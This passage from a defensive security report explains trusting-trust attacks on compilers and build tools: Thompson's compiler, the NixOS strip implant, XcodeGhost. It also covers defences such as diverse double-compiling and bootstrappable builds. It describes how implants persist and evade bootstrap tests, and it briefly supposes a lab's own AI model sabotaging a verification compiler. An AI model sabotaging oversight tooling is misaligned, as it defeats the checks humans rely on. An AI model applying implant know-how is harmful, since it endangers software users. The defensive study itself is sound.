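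Checking a proof is also slow. It takes about 49 seconds, while repeating the compilation, which the method is meant to avoid, takes a few thousandths of a second. The verifier already needs the source file to compute its hash, so at these sizes it would be far quicker to run ChibiCC again and compare the output. The time to check a proof hardly grows with the size of the program, so checking could eventually be faster than repeating a very long compilation, but producing proofs for such compilations is not yet practical.

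The method would be more useful to a laboratory that wants to keep its source secret. A zero-knowledge proof can hide its inputs, so a developer could in principle show that unpublished source with a certain hash produced a certain image. Ron and Monperrus set this property aside because they assume that everyone can see the source. The proof also covers only the step from C to assembly, so a developer would still have to account for the assembler, the linker and the tool that packs the enclave image.

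The security tests involved changing the compiler, the source or the output, or reusing an old receipt, and the check rejected every attempt. This is reassuring but not surprising, since each change alters something that the receipt fixes. The tests did not include forging a proof, which is how someone would attack the system itself. For the next few years, a laboratory that wants to avoid relying on one chip maker will get more from a second build on another vendor's hardware than from these proofs.

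### Faithful builds of harmful code

Reproducible builds do not expose the 2015 sudo patch, which a compiler bug turned into a backdoor. The other two methods would not expose it either, because an enclave would sign a correct record of the build and a proof of the compilation would be valid. Levsen says that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly. Arko and Asad write that attestation proves where software came from, "not software intent".

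The checks still make an insider's task harder, because someone with access to the build server can no longer alter the image there unnoticed and has to change the source or one of the tools instead. A change to the source has to pass review, and the repository records the name of whoever made it. The log of an attestable build also shows which images contain the change, so an investigation is much faster.

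A change to a tool may leave no such trace. Debian's rebuilders install the same compiler binary that Debian used, and the builder image of Hugenroth and colleagues already contains its compilers. Ron and Monperrus let the developer give the compiler binary to the verifier, partly because compiling it from source would require another compiler, which would also need checking.

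## The trusting-trust attack on compilers and other build tools

Compiler developers usually compile each new version with an older one. In a trusting-trust attack, an attacker alters one compiler binary so that it alters every later version in the same way, while the compiler's source code stays clean. A team can review all of its own source, reproduce its enclave image on several machines and still approve an image that leaks weights if every machine used the altered compiler.

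### From Multics to Unix

In the early 1970s the US Air Force examined whether Multics, a time-sharing operating system, could hold classified data for users with different clearances. Karger and Schell, two officers who broke into the system, also considered how an intruder could keep access after the maintainers had fixed the original flaw (*Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*, 1974). They thought the best place to hide a change was the compiled binary of a system routine, because the change would not appear in the source listings, although the next recompilation would erase it.

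Karger and Schell proposed altering the compiler for PL/I, the language in which most of the Multics supervisor was written. Whenever the compiler processed part of the supervisor, it would add a trap door (a backdoor). The compiler was also written in PL/I, so it could add the same behaviour to each new copy of itself. They described this attack but did not build it. They planted a simpler trap door in one Multics routine, and estimated that the compiler version might cost five times as much as the break-ins they had carried out. They thought a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times that cost nominal.

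Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, built a C compiler that altered login, the program that checks passwords, so that it also accepted a password he knew. He described the compiler in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) and credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify.

Russ Cox asked Thompson for the code in 2023 and, according to Thompson, was the first to do so. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975 and runs it on an emulated Unix of the period. The code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It changes text as the compiler reads a source file, which is simpler than the pattern matching deep inside the compiler that Cox had imagined.

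### How the implant survives a clean rebuild

A compiler binary can contain information that its source doesn't. Thompson's example is the vertical tab, a control character with character code 11. Suppose a developer wants to let C programs write it as \v. The existing compiler rejects \v, so the developer puts the number 11 into the compiler's source, then compiles and installs the result. The new binary translates \v into 11, so the developer can replace the number in the source with \v. After that, the number 11 appears nowhere in the source, but each new binary inherits it from the previous one.

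An implant can persist in the same way. Let *C*(*x*) be the binary that compiler *C* produces from source *x*. Let *s* be the clean source of the compiler, and *t* the source of a program the attacker wants to alter, such as the one that receives the weight key. An honest compiler *H* that was built with itself satisfies *H*(*s*) = *H*. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker adds two passages to a private copy of *s*. One makes the compiler recognise *t* and put a leak into its binary. The other makes the compiler recognise *s* and put both passages into the new compiler.
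2. The attacker compiles this copy with *H*, which produces a malicious compiler, *M*.
3. The attacker installs *M* as the official compiler and deletes the private copy, so that only the clean *s* remains.
4. A cautious colleague recompiles the compiler from *s*. The installed compiler is *M*, so the colleague gets *M* again.

From then on,

*M*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) plus the leak

*M*(*s*) = *M*

*M*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for any other *x*

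The same clean source *s* therefore has two binaries that reproduce themselves, and nobody can tell by reading *s* which of them is on the machine. The second passage has to contain a copy of itself, which it can do using the same technique as a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

Cox compiled the same clean source with both compilers. The clean compiler produced a file of 10,724 bytes, and the malicious one produced a file of 12,918 bytes. Anyone with both files could see the difference, but a user who has only the malicious compiler has nothing to compare its output with. The first malicious binary differed from the next by a few bytes because it contained the name of its source file. After one more round of compilation, the copies were identical.

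Many compiler projects, including GCC, run a bootstrap test in which the compiler compiles its own source repeatedly and the last two binaries must match. The test catches many accidental errors. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, notes that a malicious compiler can still pass the test, as the equation *M*(*s*) = *M* implies.

An implant's trigger is the condition that makes it act, and its payload is what it then does. *M* has two triggers, the source of the target program and the source of the compiler, each with its own payload. The altered login program has another trigger, the secret password. Karger and Schell's trap door in Multics responded only to a 72-bit password, so that no ordinary user would set it off by accident. A narrow trigger also makes testing for the implant nearly useless, since a tester would have to supply the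 right input by chance.

Thompson's code did nothing when a user asked the compiler to print the text it was about to compile, because the added lines would have been visible there. Wheeler reports that Thompson's demonstration also subverted the disassembler, the tool that turns a binary back into readable instructions, to hide the implant.

### Rebuilders that share a compiler

Suppose that five organisations rebuild an enclave image and, like Debian's rebuilders, install the same compiler binary that the original build used. If that binary is *M*, each of them gets *M*(*t*), and the five hashes match. They would also match if the compiler were clean, so matching hashes don't help to decide whether it is. Adding rebuilders cannot reduce the risk from a compiler they all share, just as adding reviewers cannot reduce the risk from shared blind spots.

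A majority vote between rebuilders could reject the clean image. If only one of the five used a compiler without the implant, its hash would differ from the other four. A key service that accepts the majority result would then approve the implanted image, and an administrator might mistake the clean machine for a faulty one and install the standard compiler on it. Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, similarly warns that when several compilers are compared, the one whose output differs may be the only one without the implant. A laboratory should therefore find out why a rebuild produced a different hash before it releases a key.

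Diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds the compiler using an independent second compiler, is the standard test for this attack. Wheeler explains why several seemingly obvious remedies don't work. A buyer who accepts only source and compiles everything locally still needs a compiler. Programs in an interpreted language need an interpreter, which somebody had to compile. Production compilers are too large and change too often for people to compare the binary with its source by hand. Using two compilers that build each other is not enough because, as Skrimstad points out, an implant could pass from one to the other and back.

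### How long an implant lasts

*M* can reproduce only while it recognises the compiler's source. If the developers rewrite the passage it looks for, *M* produces a clean compiler, and the implant disappears without anyone learning it was there. An attacker can make the match broader, but *M* is then more likely to damage other programs.

Thompson's implant ended because of a bug. A Bell Labs group that maintained a version of Unix called PWB was induced to copy the compiler, and its login program later acquired the backdoor too. According to Cox, the group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, because the implant added a zero byte to a piece of stored text. The group eventually got a clean compiler. Wheeler's dissertation says that nobody ever detected the attack, and Thompson said in 2023 that the group never found out what the problem was. The group may never have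 identified the cause, but it had clearly noticed a symptom. A bootstrap test would probably have failed too, because successive binaries differed.

In a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, Skrimstad built a similar implant for a modern compiler, the official one for Go. Its harmless payload changed the message printed by a "Hello, World!" program. The implant worked on version 1.11beta1 but not on 1.10.3, the stable release at the time, because the compiler's source had changed between the two.

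Skrimstad wrote the implant for a single version and did not try to make it last, so this may overstate how fragile the attack is. He argues that large compilers keep much of their code unchanged for years, so an implant could persist for a long time. Cox's demonstration for Go, written five years later, gives this some support. It alters the same function, and the line of source it looks for seems to be the one Skrimstad changed in 2018. An implant that relied only on that line might therefore have lasted five years. One line in one compiler isn't much evidence, but an attacker who keeps access to the compiler can also replace an implant that stops working.

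The Go project has an additional protection. Each release builds with an earlier one, in a chain going back to version 1.4, which was written in C. Anyone can rebuild the chain from there and compare the result with the official binaries. An implant planted in a later Go binary would not be in the rebuilt one.

As of 2018, Skrimstad knew of no documented trusting-trust attack outside demonstrations. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack would leave few traces. Cox remarks that nobody needs Thompson's backdoor when there are far easier ways to attack a supply chain, which may be a simpler explanation for the lack of cases.

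### XcodeGhost and W32/Induc

Criminals have attacked build tools with simpler methods. In September 2015, researchers discovered XcodeGhost, a malicious copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone applications. Downloads from Apple's servers were slow in China, so many developers got Xcode from colleagues or a Chinese file-sharing service. In the malicious copy, someone had replaced library files that Xcode builds into applications. The security group Pangu Team counted at least 3,418 affected applications, according to Skrimstad. One was a version of WeChat, a messaging service with 570 million daily users at the time, only some of whom used iPhones.

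The developers' own source code was clean, and the applications reached the App Store under those developers' names. The applications collected information about the phone, sent it to a remote server, and could display a fake request for the user's iCloud password.

XcodeGhost added malicious code to applications but did not copy itself into later versions of Xcode, so a developer could get rid of it by installing Apple's version and rebuilding. If the builds had been reproducible, a single rebuild with the genuine tool would also have exposed it. The nearest equivalent for an enclave team is an altered copy of the CUDA toolkit on an internal mirror. Pinning the toolkit by hash would catch this, unless the team took the hash from the same mirror.

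W32/Induc, a virus that infected the Windows programming environment Delphi, also reproduced, but in a different way from Thompson's compiler. When someone ran an infected program, the virus looked for a Delphi installation on the same computer. If it found one, it added itself to the source of a standard library file, compiled the result and replaced the original with it. Every program built there afterwards contained the virus and could infect the next developer's Delphi. The first two variants seem to have done nothing except reproduce, but the third downloaded other malware, including a password stealer.

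Thompson's implant was in the compiler's binary and spread when someone rebuilt the compiler, whereas Induc normally left that binary alone and spread when someone ran an infected program. Induc probably reached more computers this way than a compiler implant would have, but it was also easier to find. Antivirus software could detect the copies, and a developer could remove Induc by restoring the library file and deleting the infected programs. Unlike XcodeGhost, it didn't depend on developers downloading a malicious copy of their tools.

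An attacker who wants one laboratory's weights has little reason to spread an implant as widely as Induc did. A one-step change to the compiler would be enough if the laboratory never replaces that compiler. Self-reproduction becomes useful when the laboratory rebuilds its tools from source, as a careful laboratory would.

### The attack carried by an ordinary utility

Thompson said he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler or a loader. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses strip, a GNU utility that removes symbols and other information from finished programs. Strip never reads source code. NixOS runs it by default on nearly every package after compilation, whatever language the package was written in.

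NixOS builds its toolchain from a bootstrap seed, a set of about twenty ready-made programs that includes a C compiler, a shell and strip. Malka and colleagues assume an attacker who can replace one executable in the seed but cannot change any source code or build recipe. They suggest the attacker could do this by breaking into the system that makes or publishes the seed, making an authorised update to it, or persuading the maintainers to adopt a new one.

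When NixOS compiles a new copy of strip from clean source, the old copy processes the new binary and adds the implant. The new copy later does the same to its successor. NixOS rebuilds its basic tools in several stages, until the finished toolchain no longer refers to any file in the seed. The last strip still carried the implant, but a list of the finished toolchain's runtime dependencies would not include the seed.

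A tool can carry this attack if the bootstrap uses a ready-made copy of it before building it from source, an earlier copy modifies a newly built one, and the modified copy later does the same job. Malka and colleagues checked nearly forty utilities that the NixOS build runs directly, and the table gives their main results.

| Tool | Ready-made copy comes first | Old copy modifies the new one | New copy later does the same |
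|---|---|---|---|
| strip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patchelf, which adjusts where programs look for libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| install and cp, which copy files | Yes | Depends on the package | Depends on the package |
| make, sed, grep, patch, tar, gzip, xz, ln, rm, mkdir | Yes | No | No |

The last row may understate the risk. These tools don't normally rewrite finished programs, but some unpack or edit source code before compilation, and Thompson's implant also worked by changing source text. The survey also left out commands that packages run indirectly through their own build scripts.

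To measure how far the implant would spread, Malka and colleagues built the NixOS graphical installer with the altered seed. The payload made each affected program print a line of text as a marker when it started. The complete installer, with 1,199 package outputs, built without a failure. It contained 3,799 programs that a user can start. Of the 3,791 that run from the command line, 3,790 printed the marker, including sudo, git, the Python interpreter, and programs written in Rust and Go.

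Firefox was the exception, because its build recipe turns stripping off. The payload printed nothing during builds, so that the extra text would not make a package's own tests fail. The researchers then ran the functional tests for the graphical system, and none failed. These tests install NixOS on a virtual machine and operate its applications much as a user would.

These tests show that an implant can reach almost every program without breaking anything the tests cover. The researchers made their implant easy to detect, however, so the tests do not measure how hard a real one would be to find. A real attacker could make the implant only copy itself from one strip to the next until it reached its target, perhaps years later. Malka and colleagues expect this to be extremely hard to detect. That seems right for ordinary testing, but every copy of strip would still contain the altered bytes,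 which an analyst could find.

The prototype handles ordinary executables on 64-bit x86 Linux, but not shared libraries or programs for other processors. The researchers consider this a simplification, not a basic limit of the method. The experiment covered only one bootstrap of one version of NixOS. Other distributions bootstrap their tools differently and may not run strip by default, so the same implant might not spread there. If a distribution makes its next seed from packages it built with the current one, the implant could pass into the next seed, but nobody has yet tested how many years of updates it would survive.

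The implant should be less fragile than Thompson's. It finds the next strip by the program's name, so rewriting all of strip's source would not stop it. It depends on the layout of finished program files, which probably changes more slowly than a compiler's source. A rebuild from the same seed reproduces the implant exactly. A comparison that replaces only the compiler would also miss it, since the same strip would process both results.

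### An enclave image built with a subverted tool

An enclave team may well choose Nix to make its builds reproducible. If the team's copy of the Nix toolchain contained an implant like this one, so would the enclave image, and the key service would release the key, as it would have for an image with the xz-utils backdoor.

The prototype as it stands would not leak weights, even with a harmful payload. It acts once when a program starts and then lets the program run normally, whereas an inference server receives the key and decrypts the weights later. A leak would need code that stays active. Malka and colleagues think more elaborate payloads are possible but expect them to be harder to write and more likely to break programs. PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA libraries are mostly shared libraries, which the prototype can't alter. This protects them only partly, because the Python interpreter, which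 was among the affected programs, loads them into its own process.

An insider would need to change one binary that the build trusts. In many laboratories, the people who maintain the build machines' base image or the internal mirror can probably do this, even though they may have no right to change the enclave's source. Reviewers of the source would never see the change. The insider would need access only briefly, because the finished toolchain would keep the implant even if the insider restored the original seed after one bootstrap with an altered one.

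Reproducible builds help in that case if someone rebuilds the toolchain itself. A colleague who obtains the seed separately and repeats the whole bootstrap would get a toolchain that differs from the altered one. Rebuilding only the enclave image with the finished toolchain would not reveal the alteration. The laboratory should record the seed's hash at every bootstrap and have at least one rebuilder start from the seed instead of from the laboratory's own tools.

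Wheeler warns that an attacker could put the malicious code into a compiler's source, get it accepted through carelessness or with an accomplice's help, and remove it in a later version. An insider with commit rights to a compiler that the laboratory maintains would also have this option. The compiler's binary would then pass the implant on to later versions. Reviewers who read only the current source would find it clean, so they would also have to read every version that the laboratory used to build a later one. The repository's history would still contain the evidence, unless the insider could rewrite that history.

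An outsider would have to get the altered binary into a public seed or compiler package, or break into the laboratory's own build system. The first route resembles Jia Tan's, with the advantage that reviewers cannot read a seed, because it consists of binaries. However, maintainers replace seeds much less often than ordinary packages, so the outsider has fewer opportunities, and an implant that reaches thousands of users is more likely to be noticed by someone like Freund. The outsider also has to decide what the implant should look for. A public program such as vLLM is easy to recognise, but a laboratory's private code is harder to target unless the payload goes into every program, as it did in the NixOS experiment.

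Cox's remark about easier attacks is a good reason for a laboratory to pin its packages and review its source first, but it is less reassuring once the laboratory has done both. An insider who maintains the build machines may already find it easier to replace one tool than to get a flaw past two reviewers.

Build tools other than compilers should therefore need approval too. A team can list every program that writes to a file between compilation and measurement, including strip, patchelf, the copying tools and the program that packs the enclave image, and require two people to approve each new binary of any listed program. It can also turn off stripping for the programs that handle the key, which kept Firefox clean in the experiment and only makes the files somewhat larger. But turning off stripping protects only against an implant that spreads through strip. By the end of that bootstrap,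 nearly every other program in the build environment also carried the payload, and a different payload could have altered Firefox from one of them.

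## Diverse double-compiling

A subverted compiler survives a rebuild because the installed binary compiles the new one. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) checks the compiler against a second, unrelated one. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a few sentences in 1998. David Wheeler named it, developed it and first tried it in a 2005 paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which covers only compilers that compile themselves. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, removes that restriction and adds a formal proof.

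### The procedure

Let *A* be the compiler binary under test and *s*<sub>A</sub> its published source. *A* is supposedly the result of compiling *s*<sub>A</sub> with an earlier compiler, the parent *P*, whose source is *s*<sub>P</sub>. The parent is often an older version of the same compiler. Let *T* be the second compiler, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler. As before, *C*(*x*) is the binary that compiler *C* produces from source *x*.

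1. Repeat the official build and check that *P*(*s*<sub>A</sub>) gives *A* again. If it doesn't, the tester doesn't yet know enough about how *A* came about, and the later steps will fail too. A subverted compiler also passes this check.
2. Compile the parent's source with the second compiler: *B*<sub>1</sub> = *T*(*s*<sub>P</sub>).
3. Compile the source of the compiler under test with the result: *B*<sub>2</sub> = *B*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>A</sub>).
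4. Compare *B*<sub>2</sub> with *A*, bit for bit, on a machine the tester trusts.

If the two files are equal, *A* does what *s*<sub>A</sub> says, provided that some assumptions hold.

DDC does not require two different compilers to produce the same machine code, which they almost never would, though Wheeler complains in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that readers keep thinking it does. *B*<sub>1</sub> and *P* are different translations of the same source, *s*<sub>P</sub>, so their bytes differ, and they may even run on different processors. But *s*<sub>P</sub> determines what a compiler should output for a given input, so two correct translations of it must produce the same output when they compile *s*<sub>A</sub>, just as two correct translations of a program that prints 2 + 2 must both print 4.

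This holds only where the language defines the result. Wheeler's example is a C program that reads a number and adds one. Every correct translation prints 6 when given 5, but translations may disagree when given 2,147,483,648, because C guarantees only 16 bits for `int`. The parent's source has to avoid such cases, at least when the parent compiles *s*<sub>A</sub>.

### A clean compiler and a subverted one

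Here the compiler is built with itself, so *s*<sub>P</sub> and *s*<sub>A</sub> are the same source *s*. *H* is the honest binary and *M* is the malicious one, and each reproduces itself when it compiles *s*. A prime marks a binary that behaves the same as the unprimed one but has different bytes because a different compiler produced it. *N* is a compiler with some other implant.

| Installed compiler | Second compiler *T* | *B*<sub>1</sub> = *T*(*s*) | *B*<sub>2</sub> = *B*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) | Outcome |
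|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | Clean | *H*′ | *H* | Match |
| *M* | Clean | *H*′ | *H* | Mismatch, which exposes the implant |
| *M* | Carries the same implant | *M*′ | *M* | Match, and the tester misses the attack |
| *M* | Carries a different implant for *s* | *N*′ | *N* | Mismatch |
| *H* | Carries the implant of *M* | *M*′ | *M* | Mismatch, which casts suspicion on a clean compiler |

When the installed compiler is *M* and *T* is clean, *T* translates *s* and adds nothing, so *H*′ contains no implant to pass on.

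Diverse double-compiling gives the defender the easier job, which is rare in computer security. To get past the test, an attacker needs an implant in *T* that recognises *s* and makes exactly the same change. The attacker must also plant it before the test, while the tester can choose *T* at the last minute or use several compilers.

If *T* is clean, *B*<sub>2</sub> is a clean compiler, and a tester could install it without the comparison. Wheeler argues that this would move all the trust from *A* to *T*, whereas an attacker must subvert both to defeat the comparison. The comparison also lets one tester vouch for a binary that thousands of others already have.

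### What the proof establishes

Wheeler stated the argument in first-order logic, found the proofs with an automated theorem prover and checked them with a separate program. The main theorem is that if *B*<sub>2</sub> equals *A*, then *A* does exactly what *s*<sub>A</sub> specifies. A second theorem shows that in the benign case, where nobody has tampered with anything, *B*<sub>2</sub> always equals *A*. Without it, the main theorem could be true but useless, because untampered compilers might never pass the check. The table leaves out assumptions that only define terms.

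| Assumption | Needed to rely on a match? | Needed for an honest compiler to match? |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, on the machine used, translates *s*<sub>P</sub> correctly | Yes | Yes |
| A correct translation of *s*<sub>P</sub> compiles *s*<sub>A</sub> correctly | Yes | No |
| The tester really carried out both compilations as described | Yes | Yes |
| *s*<sub>P</sub> describes a compiler that gives the same output for *s*<sub>A</sub> every time and on every machine used | No | Yes |
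| *P* corresponds to its source *s*<sub>P</sub> | No | Yes |
| *A* came from compiling *s*<sub>A</sub> with *P* | No | Yes |

If somebody built *P* with an even older compiler, a short third proof shows that the assumption about *P* holds as long as that compiler translated *s*<sub>P</sub> correctly. The program that compares the files and the tools that copy them must also be free of subversion.

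Determinism appears only in the last column. A compiler that orders its output at random will cause false alarms, but it can't make a subverted binary look clean. A mismatch shows that some assumption failed, but not which one. It doesn't even show that *A* is wrong, because someone could have padded *A* with bytes that never run.

*T* is trusted only to translate one program, *s*<sub>P</sub>, correctly, so it must not contain any trigger for that program whose payload would affect the result. It may be slow and full of bugs, and may even contain backdoors for other programs. Nobody can usually prove that a real compiler lacks such a trigger, so Wheeler's dissertation compares a passed test to proof in a court of law, where more independent evidence makes the case stronger.

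A match also does not show whether *s*<sub>A</sub> is benign. Someone still has to read it, and *s*<sub>P</sub> too if the two differ. Wheeler gives the example of an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 that quietly added telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. DDC would not normally detect this, because the code that adds the calls can be in the compiler's source. No enclave team will read the millions of lines in GCC, but a match still helps the team because an attacker then has to put malicious code where GCC's own developers will see it and the repository will record who added it.

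Wheeler's remedy for malicious code that is in only one version of the source is to run DDC on every release before using that release to compile anything.

### Tiny C, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler first tested the technique on Tiny C, a small compiler by Fabrice Bellard. He built version 0.9.22 through a chain of older versions and used GCC 3.4.3 as the second compiler. The results didn't match, and finding out why took a lot of work.

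The files differed for two reasons, neither of them malicious. Tiny C's source converts a constant to an 8-bit number to decide whether it fits into a short instruction. Tiny C compiled that conversion wrongly, so a copy compiled by Tiny C chose longer instructions than a copy compiled by GCC, though the instructions had the same effect. The parent therefore did not correspond to its source. Tiny C also stored a 10-byte floating-point number in 12 bytes without setting the last two, which kept whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler rewrote both expressions, the files were identical.

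GCC had also started the chain of compilers that produced the Tiny C under test, so an implant in GCC might have affected both sides of the comparison. The experiment shows that the procedure works and that tiny deviations disrupt it, but it is weak evidence that Tiny C was clean.

The second demonstration included a real implant. Goerigk, a compiler verification researcher, had written a correct Lisp compiler and a deliberately corrupted one that altered a small login program. Both could reproduce themselves from the correct source. Wheeler ported them to Common Lisp and used GNU CLISP, an existing implementation of that language, as the second compiler. The result matched the correct binary but not the corrupted one. The differences included code that looked for the login program, which a correct compiler has no reason to contain. Goerigk's implant was not disguised, so an attacker's would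 probably take longer to interpret, though the mismatch would be just as clear.

GCC was harder to test. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher tried to test the GCC binary that Fedora shipped, but he couldn't regenerate it, even with help from Red Hat, because Fedora had not recorded everything that went into the build. So Wheeler compiled his own copy of GCC and used Intel's compiler, icc 11.0, as *T*. He used an old version, GCC 3.0.4, because icc could not easily compile the three newer versions he had tried.

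GCC wrote the full path of its build directory into the binary, so both builds had to use the same path. One build step relied on an obsolete form of a Unix command. Even with these problems fixed, the results differed because GCC's build copied libiberty, a support library, from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to the documentation. The finished compiler therefore contained output from two compilers. After Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, every file matched.

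Wheeler's GCC test shows that DDC can handle a compiler of industrial size, but he built the tested binary himself, so the test doesn't establish that anyone's installed GCC was clean. Repeating it on a distribution's own compiler should be easier now that projects such as Debian record the exact packages present at each build.

### Later uses

Skrimstad extended DDC to three or more starting compilers and tried it on the official Go compiler, where it detected the implant he had written. With only two starting compilers, a mismatch doesn't show which one is compromised. With three, the one that produces a different result is probably compromised, if the tester trusted all of them about equally beforehand, although it could still be the only clean one. Skrimstad adds that a match rules out an implant only in the final binary. The starting compilers may still carry implants that this source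 didn't trigger.

Wheeler names one use of DDC outside research, on GNU Mes, a small C compiler that helps to build the Guix distribution from source. Its developers compiled it on Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC, and later with Tiny C, and got the same bytes every time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because all three distributions use GCC, the GNU C library and the Linux kernel, in only slightly different versions. He also lists a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz, who built a trusting-trust attack for a hypothetical theft of Bitcoin and applied DDC as the defence.

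That is a short list for a method published in 2005. The GCC experiment suggests one reason is that each mismatch takes days to investigate and usually turns out to be an ordinary build problem. A laboratory protecting model weights can justify that work more easily than a volunteer project can.

### Choosing the second compiler

Ideally *T* shares no code with *A*, and no version of *A* ever compiled any version of *T*, since an earlier version of *A* could have put an implant in *T*. When *A* is GCC, the obvious choice for *T* is Clang, which shares little code with it. Their histories are less separate, because Clang's developers needed another compiler, commonly GCC, to build its early versions. An implant would have had to pass from GCC into Clang and still recognise GCC's source years later, which seems very unlikely. Small C compilers such as Tiny C can no longer compile GCC directly,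 because GCC's developers have moved its code to C++.

Using a compiler older than *A* also helps, because it is unlikely to contain a trigger for *A*. The tester has to be sure that the copy really is old, so Wheeler's dissertation recommends original media or several independently kept copies. A newer compiler gives less assurance, because an attacker who subverted it could have studied *A*.

The tester can also change the source instead of the compiler. Renaming variables, reordering functions or translating passages into another language may stop an implant from recognising *s*<sub>P</sub> without changing what the source means. A modest rewrite of the right passage would have disabled Skrimstad's implant. Renaming is easy to automate, but an attacker who expects it can design the implant to look for features that renaming doesn't change.

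Skeptics of diversity often cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that independently written programs fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that their programs were tested on a million inputs, whereas DDC involves a single pair of source codes. Two compilers might share a bug that affects that pair, which DDC would miss, but two teams will not write the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. Wheeler's reply seems right for DDC's purpose, but it gives no reason to worry less about ordinary compiler bugs of the kind behind the sudo patch.

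If no suitable compiler exists, the tester can write one. It can be very slow, and it needs to support only the language features that *s*<sub>P</sub> uses. Wheeler suggests keeping such a compiler secret so that attackers cannot prepare for it.

A language model could make writing the second compiler much less work. Mistakes in its compiler would nearly always cause a mismatch, which wastes time but doesn't hide an implant. The model was probably trained on GCC's source and may imitate it, but this matters less than it would for code review, because a trusting-trust implant is in the binary, not the source. A tester could also ask for a new compiler for each test, which an attacker could hardly have subverted in advance.

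Something other than *A* must compile the new compiler. As with other code that a model writes, someone other than the person who instructed the model should review it. A laboratory that worries about sabotage by its own model should use another developer's model to write the compiler.

### Subverted tools outside the compiler

The strip implant that Malka and colleagues built for NixOS raises the most serious practical objection, because a tester who replaces only the compiler gets two matching files that are both malicious. Wheeler anticipated this in his dissertation, where he writes that the tester may define "compiler" to include any tool that needs checking, up to all the software on the machine. *A* then includes strip, and *s*<sub>A</sub> includes strip's source. The tester builds the whole collection with foreign tools, uses the result to build it again, and compares everything.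 A subverted strip in *A* would differ from the clean one in *B*<sub>2</sub>.

The objection undermines the usual practice but not the theorem, because a build that passes through a subverted strip does not translate its source correctly and so breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. In his own GCC demonstration, Wheeler left the assembler, the linker and the C library outside the test and ran all the compilations on one Fedora 9 machine. An implant in a linker that both builds used could have gone unnoticed. He says that including these tools is "merely a matter of additional effort", which may be optimistic given how much effort libiberty took.

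To vary the whole environment, a tester would have to replace every program that could alter a file during the first compilation. The replacements below are examples.

| Part of the environment | What an implant there could change | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler, linker, strip | Finished program files | LLVM's versions in place of GNU's |
| Shell, make, copying tools | Source or binaries as they pass through | The versions from a BSD system |
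| C library | Anything the tools read or write | musl in place of the GNU library |
| Kernel | Files as programs open them | FreeBSD in place of Linux |
| Processor and firmware | In principle, anything | An ARM machine, or an emulator |

The tester needs the foreign tools only for the first compilation. The second must use the newly built versions of the original tools, or the output won't match byte for byte. The original tools must therefore all compile and run on the foreign system and produce programs for the original one. Build scripts that inspect the machine may behave differently there and cause false alarms. Wheeler left rebuilding an entire operating system this way to future work.

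An enclave team can start with the assembler, the linker and strip, because these tools rewrite finished programs and already have independent versions. The team should run the test on a machine with no network connection and nothing else running, as Wheeler advises. It should also use a different machine to read the installed compiler directly from the disk. Otherwise, a subverted operating system could supply a clean copy of the compiler for the comparison and keep running the malicious one.

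### Compilers with closed source

DDC needs the source code of the compiler under test (*s*<sub>A</sub>), the source code of its parent compiler (*s*<sub>P</sub>) and an exact record of how the compiler under test was built. The buyer of a closed-source compiler has none of these. Comparing its output with another compiler's can't replace DDC, because two uncompromised compilers normally produce different code from the same source.

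NVIDIA's ptxas turns intermediate GPU code into machine code. It does not translate the language that programmers normally write compilers in, so its parent is presumably an ordinary C or C++ compiler. If that parent is GCC, *s*<sub>P</sub> is public and therefore available to the buyer. NVIDIA could rebuild GCC with Clang, compile ptxas with that GCC and compare the output with the released file. This would rule out an implant inherited from the parent, subject to the usual assumptions, and would take a modest amount of work if NVIDIA's builds are already reproducible.

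Outsiders would have to take NVIDIA's word for the result. Wheeler proposes that widely trusted organisations could run DDC on important compilers and publish the hashes of the matching source and binary, without publishing the source. If NVIDIA let an independent auditor read the ptxas source, the auditor could also run DDC on it, but would have to repeat the work for each release a laboratory wants to use.

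A laboratory could make DDC a condition of a large purchase, much as Wheeler suggests governments should demand the source of compilers for critical software. AMD's GPU compiler is open source, so a buyer could test it without asking anybody.

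## Building the toolchain from a small readable seed

Diverse double-compiling tests an existing compiler binary. A team can also avoid inheriting a compiler binary by starting from a bootstrap seed small enough for one person to check every byte, then building each larger tool from source with the tools before it.

The best-known example is GNU Guix, a Linux distribution that can also serve as a package manager on other systems. Like most distributions, Guix used to start from ready-made copies of a shell, the basic utilities, GCC, the GNU linker and the GNU C library. These totaled about 250 megabytes, which the Guix manual describes as next to impossible to inspect. By June 2020, the developers had cut this to a quarter of that size. In April 2023, GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that the builds of more than 22,000 packages now started from a 357-byte program.

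The announcement also gives the definition used by Bootstrappable Builds, the volunteer project behind much of this work. Software is bootstrappable if it does not depend on a binary that nobody can build from source.

### From 357 bytes to GCC

The seed is a very simple assembler called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, skips the comments and writes the corresponding bytes. For example, one line of its own source contains the digits 58 and a comment explaining that this instruction fetches the number of arguments, and hex0 turns that line into one byte.

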